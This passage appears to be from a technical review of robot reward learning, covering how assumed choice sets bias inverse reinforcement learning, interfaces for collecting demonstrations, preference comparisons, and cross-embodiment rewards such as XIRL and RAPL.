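If the robot assumes the person had too many options, it concludes that she likes spilling coffee, and if it assumes too few, it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that these are the worst cases in general, under strong assumptions. They assume that the person always picks the best option she has and that no two trajectories earn the same reward. They also assume that the robot's set of options contains whatever she did, which the robot can ensure by adding it after seeing it. Under these assumptions, every candidate reward gives her choice a probability of either 1 or 0.

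Proposition 1 compares the robot's confidence, measured by entropy, with that of a robot that knows the true choice set. A robot that assumes too many options is either overconfident or equally confident, and one that assumes too few is either overcautious or equally confident. Extra options enlarge the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so they can lower the probability of the person's choice but never raise it. Since that probability is 1 or 0, lowering it rules out a reward, and removing options can only bring rewards back in. The proof counts the remaining rewards, and the claim about entropy follows if the robot initially considered all rewards equally probable.

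Propositions 2 and 3 cover the worst cases. If Ĉ is too large, it may contain an option she didn't have that beats her choice under her true reward. The robot then rules out her true reward and may become certain of a false one. If Ĉ is too small, at worst it contains only her choice, which is then trivially the best option under every reward, so the robot's belief doesn't change. An estimate that is too small can't mislead the robot, because the robot compares her choice only with alternatives she really had and passed over.

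One might think that a patient robot could collect the true choice set by recording everything the person demonstrates. Proposition 4 shows why this takes too long. She is trying to teach the task, so she avoids her bad options, and the robot rarely sees them. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that her worst option turns up at least once in N demonstrations is at most

1 − [(n − 2 + e^β) / (n − 1 + e^β)]^N,

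where n is the number of options in C_H. The proof looks for the case in which the worst option is as likely as possible, which is when a single option scores 1 and all the others score 0. If she can only tilt the cup or turn it over, and β = 5, the chance of her turning it over is about 0.7% per demonstration. After 50 demonstrations there is still at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen it happen.

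So the robot has to invent her alternatives. The algorithm starts with her demonstrations and adds variations of three kinds, each similar to what she did or simpler:

- **Noisy:** the same trajectory with small random deformations, as if her hand had slipped.
- **Sparse:** a trajectory close to hers that needs less input from the joystick. The algorithm minimizes ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁², where ξ is her trajectory, U is a sequence of joystick commands and g(U) is the trajectory they produce. The number λ sets how much simplicity counts against closeness.
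- **Consistent:** a trajectory close to hers in which the joystick moves less from one moment to the next. The second term becomes λ Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖², where u_t is the command at time t.

If these variations spill more coffee than she did, the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright, and can carry it better than she did. This inference depends on the easier alternatives being worse at what she cares about. If keeping the cup upright were easier than tilting it, the robot would infer from the same demonstration that she was trying to spill the coffee.

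Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm on simulated people in four tasks, at several levels of β. One person steered towards a goal but could see only nearby lava. Another balanced a pole and a third landed a spacecraft, and neither could change commands quickly. The fourth had to guide three cars while controlling one at a time. They compared the algorithm with a robot that knew the true choice set, a standard robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and one that used only noisy variations. The standard robot was overconfident, while both kinds of small choice set made the robot cautious. The full algorithm did well at recovering what the person wanted.

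Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to control a real arm with seven joints. They had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the system added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved sideways. Each student demonstrated every task three to five times. The full algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately than either the standard method or noisy variations alone, and its behaviour had lower regret, here measured against the best possible trajectory. The paper reports these results only in a chart. The students also rated the full algorithm higher, with differences significant at the 1% level.

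The study tested a few able-bodied students with artificial handicaps, so it provides little evidence about how well the alternatives would fit somebody with a tremor or a weak grip. It also doesn't show that a small set of alternatives is enough. The method with only noisy variations also used a small set and did worse, so performance depends a lot on which alternatives the set contains.

### Too many options or too few

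Freedman and colleagues give the opposite advice, to err towards a large assumed set. The two papers also disagree about confidence. In the gridworlds, robots with too small a set tended to be overconfident and robots with too large a set underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse. Both papers measure confidence by comparing the robot's entropy with that of a robot that knows the true set, so the disagreement isn't just about what confidence means.

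Part of the explanation is β. In both analyses the person always picks her best option, but only Jonnavittula and Losey's robot assumes this. Freedman and colleagues' robot allows for mistakes. If a robot allows for no mistakes, an observation that counts against a reward rules it out permanently, so no imaginary option can bring it back. If the robot allows for mistakes, an imaginary option can also cancel some of the true evidence. In the short cleaner example, when the robot imagined that she could reach the top shelf, it lost confidence in a true belief with one pair of candidate rewards and gained confidence in a baseless belief with another. So there is no general rule for whether imaginary options make a robot that allows for mistakes more or less confident.

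This can't be the whole explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey found the same pattern in simulations with finite β. But their simulated people all had limitations that hindered them in the task, and the large set contained everything anyone could demonstrate. Freedman and colleagues drew both sets at random. An experiment that varied both β and the choice sets on the same task would be needed to separate these influences.

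The advice about size is easier to reconcile. Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs cover sets that contain only real options and sets that contain all the real options plus others. They don't cover sets that miss some real options and include some imaginary ones, where Freedman and colleagues found the largest regret. A designer who aims for a small set still has to guess which options belong in it, and a wrong guess can produce a set of this kind. A larger set is less likely to miss real options but more likely to include something the person couldn't do.

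A designer should therefore care less about the size of the set than about how certain it is that the person had each option. The designer should include options she surely had, especially easy and unhelpful ones such as going home without wiping anything, and leave out doubtful ones, especially if they would have been better than what she did. For the short cleaner, wiping the top shelf should be left out until somebody has checked that she can reach it.

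Econometric work supports this without assuming that people never make mistakes. Under the Boltzmann formula, the relative probability of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Daniel McFadden used this property in 1978 to show that a researcher can estimate tastes from a subset of the options people really had. Crawford and colleagues build such subsets from records of what each shopper has bought. In one simulation, 30% of shoppers could choose from only two products out of five. Assuming that everyone had all five gave an average error of 57% in the estimated taste, while using each shopper's purchase history gave an error of 0.5%. The products' attributes changed from one purchase to the next, which gave shoppers much more reason to vary their choices than someone has when demonstrating the same task repeatedly.

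*Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) explains that subsets built from the choice itself can be invalid. A subset is valid if the researcher would have used the same one whichever of its options the person had chosen. Suppose a shopper buys product 1 and then product 2, and the researcher uses her history to build a set of four possible sequences, 1-1, 1-2, 2-1 and 2-2. Had she bought product 1 twice, the set would have contained only 1-1. The correction replaces the faulty sets with valid ones, which leaves the conclusions of the chocolate study essentially unchanged. The corrected average price coefficient is −1.740 if the assumed set contains every bar and −0.775 if it contains only bars the shopper had bought before. In simulations, even the faulty sets had given nearly unbiased estimates, so the flaw may matter little in practice.

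Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm also builds the set from the choice, because it compares each demonstration only with simpler ones. Suppose a user doesn't care how complicated the motion is and makes an elaborate one by chance. Since she passed over simpler motions, the robot may conclude that she wanted the elaborate one. This isn't a problem in the proofs, where she always picks her best option, but it could be when a real person fumbles with a joystick.

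### Whether people make the same allowance

People constantly judge each other's abilities, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that these judgments often agree, so people must share some of the assumptions a robot would need. One experiment suggests that infants already make such judgments. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds a woman who switched on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. Thirteen infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and another 14 saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own heads to turn on the light. Only three infants in the second group (21%) did so, according to Science News' *Infants emerge as picky imitators*.

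Gergely, Bekkering and Király conclude in the conference paper *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copy a new action only if it looks like the most rational one available. If a demonstrator's hands are full, she has few options besides using her head, so her choice doesn't show that the head matters. If her hands are free and she still uses her head, she must have had some reason not to use her hands.

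Later experiments cast doubt on this reading. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) reports the same difference, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were full. But in another group, which the experimenters had familiarized beforehand, 11 of 15 copied it even though her hands were full. The Max Planck Society's statement on this research, *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*, attributes the original result to distraction.

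Another explanation is that infants copy the movements their own bodies can match, since they need their hands on the table to lean forward. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) describes an experiment in which infants copied most often when the adult's hands lay on the table or held two balls there. Its own experiments found no evidence of rational inference either. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results with the balls have other explanations too. The original study is still a good illustration of the inference but is weak evidence that infants make it. Testing a robot this way presents the same difficulty, since a robot that copies less when the person's hands are full may just be responding to an unfamiliar image.

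The evidence for adults is better. Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the routes that travellers took through mazes and asked what each traveller preferred. In the hard case, where the traveller hadn't noticed the shortcuts and mostly ended up at the goal she liked less, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other cases. People's judgments had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the model that inferred only the reward, though the reported significance levels are consistent with a comparison of only four scenarios. The researchers also asked whether the traveller had realized that she could use the shortcuts, which may have prompted participants to think about her options.

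### Checking the assumed set

A designer doesn't need to measure everything a person can do. They can start by running the inference with and without each option the person may not have had, to see whether the conclusion changes. Crawford and colleagues similarly use a statistical test to check whether two assumed sets of options give different estimates. For 66% of their sample, the price coefficient differed at the 1% significance level depending on whether the set contained all chocolate bars or only earlier purchases. In the cleaner's case, the conclusion about the top shelf depends on whether she can reach it, so her reach is worth measuring. How much she can lift doesn't affect that conclusion, but it would matter if the robot were trying to learn about the heavy vase.

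The measurements should match the conditions in which she works. Her reach should be measured from the floor if there is nothing to climb on, and from a chair if she is willing and able to climb onto one. Ability is often a matter of degree, so it may be better to record how often she succeeds in several attempts than whether she succeeded once.

Measurements don't capture what she noticed or thought of, so the robot should also ask. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot check its assumed choice set with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. It should ask about the option its conclusion depends on, such as "Could you have wiped the top shelf today?" or "Did you see the stepladder?" A designer can also avoid having to guess the choice set by asking her to compare two robot trajectories.

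Finally, the robot should flag anything she does that it had assumed was impossible. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm adds every demonstration to the set automatically, which is convenient but discards the warning unless the robot records it first. If a cleaner climbs onto a chair when the robot thought she couldn't climb, its other assumptions about her may be wrong too. But flags can't reveal when the robot has assumed she can do something that she can't. The short cleaner could work in the kitchen for years without doing anything the robot thought impossible, while it went on believing that she can reach the top shelf.

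## Choosing what to collect from people

A designer who can't find out what options the cleaner had may still be able to give her different ones. If the cleaner steers the robot with a joystick, or picks the better of two videos of it, her options differ from those she has when she cleans with a cloth, and the designer knows more about them. But someone's abilities limit every kind of evidence, and whose they are matters when choosing what to collect.

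### People acting with their own bodies

Videos of people at work are plentiful, and making them doesn't require a robot. They show the cleaner using her full abilities, so they can include the climb onto the chair. The drawbacks are that her choice set is a human one and that no amount of video records it.

The person's motions may not suit the robot either. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *HoMMI* that earlier methods for learning from recordings made at a person's eye level still needed extra data from a remotely controlled robot.

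### Moving the robot instead

In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot while it records her commands. In hand-guiding, or kinaesthetic teaching, she physically moves its arm. Either way, her choice set contains only things the robot can do, and there is no correspondence problem.

A person demonstrating a task can't show everything the robot can do, because she also has to get the motion through the interface. The students who spilled coffee with a badly matched joystick had this problem. In *Embodiment Adaptation from Interactive Trajectory Preferences*, Walton, Migliori and Reeder describe a game in which the player lands a spacecraft by firing its thrusters with three keys. People tend to fail at it, and the researchers suspect that the keys are an unnatural way to steer. If so, a crash mostly reflects the controls rather than what the player wanted.

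Hand-guiding has different limits. Walton and colleagues point out that the person must share the robot's space and be able to pose its limbs efficiently. The short cleaner can't hold a gripper against a shelf she can't reach, but she could send it there with a joystick, so the interface can determine whether she is able to show what she wants. Teleoperation is more flexible here, but Xu and colleagues describe it as slow, costly and hard to use with mobile robots in varied places.

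### Giving the person the robot's hand

A compromise is to give the person a copy of the robot's gripper. Many current devices are modeled on the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a handheld gripper with a camera. The system records the gripper's path, and the robot later follows it. The person's arm is still human even though the gripper is close to the robot's, so the short cleaner still can't reach the top shelf, and she may make motions that the robot can't follow.

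Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) count a recorded gripper position as feasible if the robot's joints can reach it, no joint has to turn faster than its limit, and the arm doesn't hit itself. Normally the person recording finds out about a violation only when the robot replays the recording. The *FeasibleCap* system checks all three conditions 60 times a second during recording and shows the result on a phone attached to the gripper. A virtual robot arm on the screen turns yellow near a limit and red beyond it, and the phone vibrates as a warning. This feedback improved replay success, most of all for tossing objects, where small differences in speed matter. Yin and colleagues also cite a much larger effect reported for ARMADA, a system that tracks people's hands and shows them a virtual robot in a headset. With ARMADA's feedback, 71.1% of recordings replayed successfully, compared with 1.3%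 without it.

*RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme figure from a small user study. Five people with little experience of controlling robot arms each moved a box with a handheld gripper, ten times with a virtual robot in view and ten times without. The recorded motions exceeded the robot's joint limits in 3 of 50 attempts with the virtual robot and 16 of 50 without it. When the virtual robot was in view, participants also lined up their gripper with the robot's before each attempt, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the robot from that of a better starting position.

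The participants also moved more slowly when they could see the virtual robot, apparently to let it catch up. This helps if the robot is meant to copy their movements, but it could lead to the wrong reward if the learning method assumes they were free to move faster, because the method would treat their slowness as a preference.

Discarding bad recordings afterward raises the same issue. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) describes a system that replays each recording in simulation and throws out the whole episode if part of it breaks the robot's limits. Let F be the set of motions that the robot can replay. Under the Boltzmann formula, the probability that the person chose motion a, given that her recording survived, is

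P(a | r, a in F) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(c)), where the sum is over every c in both C_H and F.

So filtering doesn't distort the inference if the designer also removes the discarded motions from the assumed choice set, Ĉ. Suppose the cleaner's reward is 3 for wiping fast, 2 for wiping slowly and 0 for not wiping, and the robot can't replay fast wiping. With β = 1, 88% of the surviving recordings should show slow wiping. If Ĉ still included fast wiping, the predicted share would be only 26%, and the robot would attribute the extra slow wiping to some other cause. But correcting Ĉ doesn't recover the discarded evidence, so if every good way of doing a task lies outside F, the task disappears from the data.

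Even when a person demonstrates with a gripper that matches the robot's, the robot still has to learn what to do with the rest of its body. Xu and colleagues added a camera on the person's head so that the robot could learn to look around for things. Copying the head's position and angle often required motions the robot couldn't make, since its neck turns in only two ways, so they recorded the point the person was looking at and let the robot find its own way to look there. Their system succeeded in 90% of trials at putting laundry in a bin, 85% at delivering a box to a trolley and 80% at laying out a table mat, with 20 trials per task. A version that copied the head motion and used ordinary camera images succeeded in 0%, 45% and 0%. The two versions also processed images differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new way of looking. In the delivery task, though, the researchers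 found that the simpler version failed to turn toward an unseen trolley because the robot's body couldn't carry out the head motions.

Contact also remains a problem. In *HandUMI* (2026), a robot trained on data from a hand-worn gripper folded a towel in 12 of 20 attempts with one learning method and 7 of 20 with another. The paper also notes that the geometry of contact still depends on the body making contact. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends using handheld data to supplement data from the actual robot, which also captures how the robot's motors respond.

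### Comparing the robot's own motions

The person can also watch videos of two robot motions and say which she prefers. Her choice set is then those two videos, and she doesn't need to be able to perform either motion herself.

Suppose the short cleaner watches one video in which the tall robot wipes the lower shelves and another in which it wipes all of them. As before, the two score 2 and 3 if she wants everything clean, and 2 and 1 if she wants the top shelf left alone. With β = 1, she picks the second video with a probability of 0.73 under the first reward and 0.27 under the second, so picking it raises the robot's belief that she wants everything clean from 50% to 73%. If she made the same choice for five different kitchens, the robot would be 99% sure. Five days of watching her with the wrong choice set had made it 99% sure of the opposite. (Asking about the same kitchen five times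 would be less useful, since she would probably just remember her answer.)

The best-known early success is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted one of their simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, to do backflips. Nobody can demonstrate that with their own body, and it is hard to write a reward for it, but people can recognize a backflip when they see one.

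Three processes ran at the same time. The robot tried out behaviour and used reinforcement learning to increase its predicted reward. The system cut this behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and showed pairs of them to a person, who could prefer one, call them equal or decline to compare them. A neural network adjusted the predicted reward to fit the person's answers, using the Boltzmann formula for two options and assuming that 10% of answers were random. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

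The researchers answered the backflip comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye, so the backflip shows that the method can work but not how well it works for other people. Their tests on standard simulated tasks are better evidence of that, because contractors who didn't know the algorithm answered most of the comparisons. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though the researchers ran each experiment with human feedback only once. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later taught the simulated Hopper a double backflip with 300 comparisons. Its reward model took account of what had happened earlier in the motion so that it could count the turns.

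### Comparisons on real robots

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to teach a 220-gram drone to fly repeated vertical loops. One person looked at 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and gave a usable answer for 1,000. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The real drone then flew the loops without further training, and in another experiment it learned a vertical figure of eight the same way.

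The person who answered had also written a reward function for the loops by hand. Leaving out ties, this function matched that person's answers only 60.7% of the time. Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards miss much of what people value in a flight. They may be right, but with a single judge it is hard to tell whether the function missed what the person valued or the person answered inconsistently. The system also picked many pairs because its reward models disagreed on them, and the hand-written function might have matched the person's answers more often on randomly chosen pairs.

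People can find it hard to say which of two attempts at a household task is better. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that serves toast. In one attempt it uses its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The researchers therefore let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the attempts on each one. For the toast task, they collected 295 comparisons of attempts, containing more than 1,477 answers under 41 labels. Each answer took about half as long to collect as a single overall preference, because people watched each pair of videos once and judged it on several criteria.

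On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 trials per method and task. The alternatives included training on overall preferences and training on success or failure. The advantage was less clear in a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, where the method succeeded 84% of the time and the best version trained on overall preferences succeeded 79% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

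This method starts from demonstrations, so a demonstrator's limits can still affect which attempts people compare. But the robot can do more than copy the demonstrations. In another simulation, it had fast demonstrations of putting a nut on the left peg and only slow ones for the right peg, and it learned to use the right peg faster than any demonstration had shown. *CHOP* (2026) applies comparisons to robot navigation by having people judge a recorded path together with alternatives to it.

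### What comparisons miss

People can only judge what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their simulated tasks because a viewer can't see those forces. Merk and colleagues note that viewers can judge the shape of a flight but not its energy use, and that their judgment depends on the camera angle. The cleaner might prefer a video in which the robot reaches the top shelf quickly, without knowing that it nearly tipped over.

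A person's choice between two clips also depends on what she expects to happen after they end. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip the robot takes a single step and ends at the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps. She prefers the first clip if she believes the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, but the second if she believes the left edge is a dead end. She wants the same thing in both cases, but a robot that scores only the steps inside each clip would infer different rewards.

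Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T), where V(s_T) is the person's estimate of the reward still to come from the clip's final state. The robot learns r and V together. They prove that the resulting r expresses what the person wants even if her beliefs are false. They assume that some reward function can express her preferences, and that she imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and transition law, for which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. Allowing for false beliefs matters when the robot's body is unfamiliar. For example, a cleaner who doesn't know how far the robot's arm extends may reject a clip in which it parks below the top shelf, because she expects it to get stuck there.

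The clips also have to show behaviour that matters. If neither video shows the robot near the top shelf, people's answers can't indicate whether it should clean there. The clips usually come from the robot's own attempts, so its current skill limits what they can show. For example, the drones in Merk and colleagues' simulations often got stuck after half a flip. Existing recordings can be unbalanced too. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which paired successful attempts with failed ones from a collection of real robot data, found that many tasks had too few recordings or far more failures than successes.

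It also helps to keep asking people as the robot improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the ball kept going back and forth.

Finally, each answer carries little information. A choice between two videos carries at most one bit, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the backflip took "900 bits of feedback". A demonstration can carry much more, because the person picks it from many possible motions, but only if the robot knows which motions were possible. Researchers often save human effort by replacing people with learned or simulated judges, as the survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes. These judges can produce any number of answers, but they add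 no new evidence about what anyone wants.

| What the robot collects | What the person can choose from | Typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of people | whatever her own body allows | the robot mistakes inability for preference | the conclusion changes when a doubtful option leaves Ĉ |
| Teleoperation | robot motions she can produce with the controls | clumsy controls look like a preference | her demonstrations change when the controller does |
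| Hand-guiding | robot motions she can push the arm through | places beyond her reach or strength are missing | no demonstration goes there, though the robot could |
| Handheld gripper | what her own arm can do with a robot-like hand | the robot's arm can't follow | replay breaks a joint limit |
| Comparisons | the two motions she sees | the videos leave out or hide something important | she often can't tell, or the trained robot behaves oddly |

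### Learning to translate human actions

Comparisons might also make demonstrations more useful. Walton and colleagues propose using comparisons to learn a translator, π_α, which turns each human action into a robot action. The person acts, the robot carries out the translation, and after two attempts the person picks the one that better matched what she meant. The system uses these choices to learn a reward, r(a, π_α(a)), for how well the robot's action fits her action a, then improves the translator with reinforcement learning.

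In a second stage, she demonstrates the task, and a policy, π_β, learns to produce the translated actions by minimizing the average of (π_α(a) − π_β(s))², where s is the state in which she took action a. For the spacecraft game, the translator, π_α, would turn the smooth push of a joystick into separate thruster bursts. Learning the translator amounts to learning the grounding function, ψ, which a designer otherwise has to supply.

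The paper is a proposal and reports no results. The idea seems most promising where a good translation exists but is hard to write down, as with the joystick. But a robot on wheels has no action that corresponds to stepping onto a chair. The cleaner could still say which of two attempts came closer, but from that answer alone the robot couldn't tell that both had failed.

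## Writing a reward that does not depend on the body

If a robot's reward function scores the state of the shelf and ignores how anyone reached it, the robot doesn't need to climb the way the cleaner does. Only the standard for a good result has to be the same for both.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the task of putting five pens into a cup. A person would probably pick up all five and drop them in together, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one at a time. If both are filmed, most frames in either video have no counterpart in the other, because the gripper never holds five pens at once. But both videos begin with an empty cup and end with all five pens in it.

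If the robot always had the position of every pen, a designer could award a point for each pen in the cup. Getting this reward from video is harder, because the pens cover only a few pixels and the hand may cover more.

### Measuring progress in a video

XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning) learns from videos of several bodies completing the same task. The videos don't record actions, and nobody has to mark which frames correspond across them.

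A neural network called an *encoder*, φ, turns each frame into a short list of numbers, the frame's *embedding*. Zakka and colleagues used 32 numbers per frame. The aim is to train the encoder to give two frames similar embeddings when the task is equally far along in both, whichever body each one shows.

The training method, *temporal cycle-consistency*, takes each frame t from the hand's video, finds the most similar frame in the gripper's video, and then finds the frame in the hand's video most similar to that one. If the embeddings track the task, this last frame should be frame t.

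In practice the algorithm uses a weighted average of all the frames instead of a single closest one, because an average changes smoothly as the encoder learns. On the way out, frame k of the gripper's video gets the weight

α_k = exp(−‖V_t − W_k‖²) / Σ exp(−‖V_t − W_j‖²), with the sum over every frame j of the gripper's video.

V_t is the embedding of frame t in the hand's video, and W_k is the embedding of frame k in the gripper's. The trip's halfway point is the weighted average Σ α_k W_k. The formula that produced the weights α_k is then used to weight every frame of the hand's video, and averaging the frame numbers with these new weights gives μ. The loss is (μ − t)², and training adjusts the encoder to reduce it across many pairs of videos.

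Suppose each embedding is a single number and each video has three frames, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The hand's frames have embeddings 0, 0.9 and 2, and the gripper's have 0, 1 and 2. A trip from the hand's frame 1 returns to an average frame number of 0.93, so the loss is only about 0.005. Now suppose the encoder also encodes the body, adding 10 to the embedding of every gripper frame. The hand's frame 1 is then closest to the gripper's first frame, at 10, which is closest to the hand's last frame. The trip ends at frame 2 instead of frame 1, and the loss is 1. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to stop encoding the body along with the progress.

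After training, the algorithm averages the embeddings of the final frames of all the videos. This average is the *goal embedding*, g, and the reward is

r(s) = −(1/κ) · ‖φ(s) − g‖².

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the camera's picture of state s, and κ keeps the rewards in a range that suits reinforcement learning. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the picture matches the goal. A robot with any body can then learn by trial and error to raise its total reward.

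Averaging the final frames removes only what differs between them. If every demonstrator leaves a stepladder in front of the shelf, the stepladder may become part of the goal, and a robot that cleans the shelf from the floor could lose reward because its picture has no stepladder. Filming demonstrators with different bodies and tools therefore helps. The formula also favours speed, whether or not the demonstrators were in a hurry, because every moment away from the goal lowers the total.

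### Training a body that was not in the videos

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on X-MAGICAL, a simulated sweeping task seen from above, in which an agent has to push three pieces of debris into a pink zone. The agent has one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up everything at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move one piece at a time. Each body had 1,000 demonstrations, all successful, and the gripper's lasted 2.3 times as long as the long stick's on average.

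In each of four experiments, the researchers trained the encoder on three bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. They repeated the training five times and tested each agent on 50 episodes. Agents with the new body learned markedly better from XIRL's reward than from the rewards that three other methods had learned from video. The paper shows these results as learning curves and does not give success rates in the text.

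XIRL's reward also worked at least as well as the true reward, which is the fraction of debris in the zone. The true reward changes only when a piece crosses the zone's boundary, while XIRL's also rises as the agent gets closer, so the agent finds out sooner whether it is making progress. The result therefore doesn't mean that XIRL's reward describes the goal better.

The set-up simplified the task. The camera had a clear view of everything, and the agents received the exact positions of the debris, so only the reward depended on images. This is a fair way to test a reward, but a robot in a kitchen would have to cope with its own arm blocking the view.

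In the human-to-robot test, Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder on real videos of people and used its reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck, but they did not train a real robot. The arm needed less practice than when it was rewarded only for success. It also needed less than with an earlier method that requires people to pair up frames by hand, though the figures for that method came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

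They did, however, film 93 videos of people moving five pens into one cup and then into another with nine different "hands", including tweezers, kitchen tongs and a lobster costume. A bare hand took 10.8 seconds on average, and a pair of clamps took 38.1. In one video, a person left the pens in the first cup, and the learned reward rose to only about half its level for a complete performance. The encoder had trained on all nine kinds of hand, so this shows that it could follow progress in real video, but not that it could do so for a new body.

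### When some of the demonstrations fail

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success, but a real cleaner may stop halfway to answer the phone. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when the videos include failures. They took agents that were good at the sweeping task and made their actions partly random. This gave them 200 training videos for each body, split evenly by the number of blocks delivered. They trained each reward on three bodies and used it to teach the medium stick.

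When XIRL learned from 200 successful videos per body, the medium stick consistently pushed in all three blocks. When it learned from the mixed videos, the stick couldn't get any block near the zone. A wrong goal embedding can't be the whole explanation, because Mattson and colleagues had given the algorithm examples of real goal states. They suspect that cycle-consistency matched the ends of failed videos with the ends of successful ones. The learned reward did rise sharply near the end of a failed attempt, as if the agent had completed the task.

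Two methods recovered much of the loss. The first learned a reward directly from 5,000 comparisons between videos, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for the backflip, except that the two videos in a pair could show different bodies. The second sorted the videos into 18 groups by quality and used cycle-consistency only within each group. It needed about 600 ratings instead of 5,000 comparisons and worked only slightly less well. Neither did as well as XIRL with only successful videos. Mattson and colleagues also generated all the labels from the true reward, and real people would be less consistent.

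The comparison-trained reward jumped whenever a block entered the zone but gave the agent little guidance between jumps. Agents learned to push in as many blocks as they could in one go and had little incentive to return for the rest.

These results would have been hard to predict by checking the rewards against recorded videos. The reward learned from sorted groups ranked pairs of videos of the medium stick in the same order as the true reward 71% of the time. The reward XIRL learned from mixed videos did so 75% of the time, yet it trained a much worse agent. A reward can rank finished attempts quite well and still mislead a robot as it learns, because the robot needs guidance in situations that the recordings rarely show.

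### Preferences about how the job is done

Even a perfect measure of progress leaves out how the robot does the job. The cleaner may want the robot to wipe the shelf without scratching it or passing a dusty cloth over somebody's lunch. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, give the example of one person who wants coffee as quickly as possible, regardless of mess, and another who prefers that the robot take care not to spill it.

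Cycle-consistency does not train the encoder to represent scratches, because a scratch on the shelf does not change how far the wiping has progressed. Two pictures with the same embedding get the same reward.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, found this problem in a simulated task where an agent must push an object to a goal while keeping it away from a forbidden zone. The true reward is minus the object's distance from the goal, with another 2 points off when the object is too close to the zone. A reward based on cycle-consistency, trained on 500 demonstrations, gave high scores to agents that moved the object toward the goal but let it get too close to the zone.

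Their own method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses people's preferences to train the encoder. A person ranks three videos. The algorithm takes the best one, i, as a reference point, and treats the second best, j, as more similar to it than the worst, k. The probability of this judgment is

exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))],

where d is the distance between two whole videos. To calculate it, the algorithm pairs up their frames so that the total mismatch between paired embeddings is as small as possible. A frame may be split between several partners, so a slow video can match a fast one. Mathematicians call this *optimal transport*.

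Once the encoder is trained, the robot's reward at time t is

r_t = −Σ w_tk · c(φ(o_t), φ(e_k)), with the sum over every frame k of an expert's video.

Here o_t is what the camera sees at time t, e_k is the expert's frame k, c is the mismatch between two embeddings, and w_tk is how much of frame t the algorithm has paired with frame k. The robot still compares its behavior with a demonstration, but it uses features that reflect a person's preferences.

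To test RAPL on a new body, Tian and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of a Franka arm and used it to teach a simulated Kuka arm to push two objects to a goal together. The Kuka did about as well as with the true reward, while the other learned rewards rarely led to success. The correlation between RAPL's reward and the true one fell from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka. For a reward learned directly from the same number of preferences, it fell from 0.38 to 0.31. An analysis of the images suggests that RAPL did better because its reward depended heavily on the objects and the goal, while the directly learned reward depended heavily on the robot arm and the background.

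In another test, a short stick pushed objects together to the goal about 60% of the time. A medium stick that learned from the short stick's encoder succeeded about 80% of the time. The medium stick's extra length makes it better suited to the job, and it could benefit from this advantage because the reward did not mainly measure resemblance to the short stick's movements.

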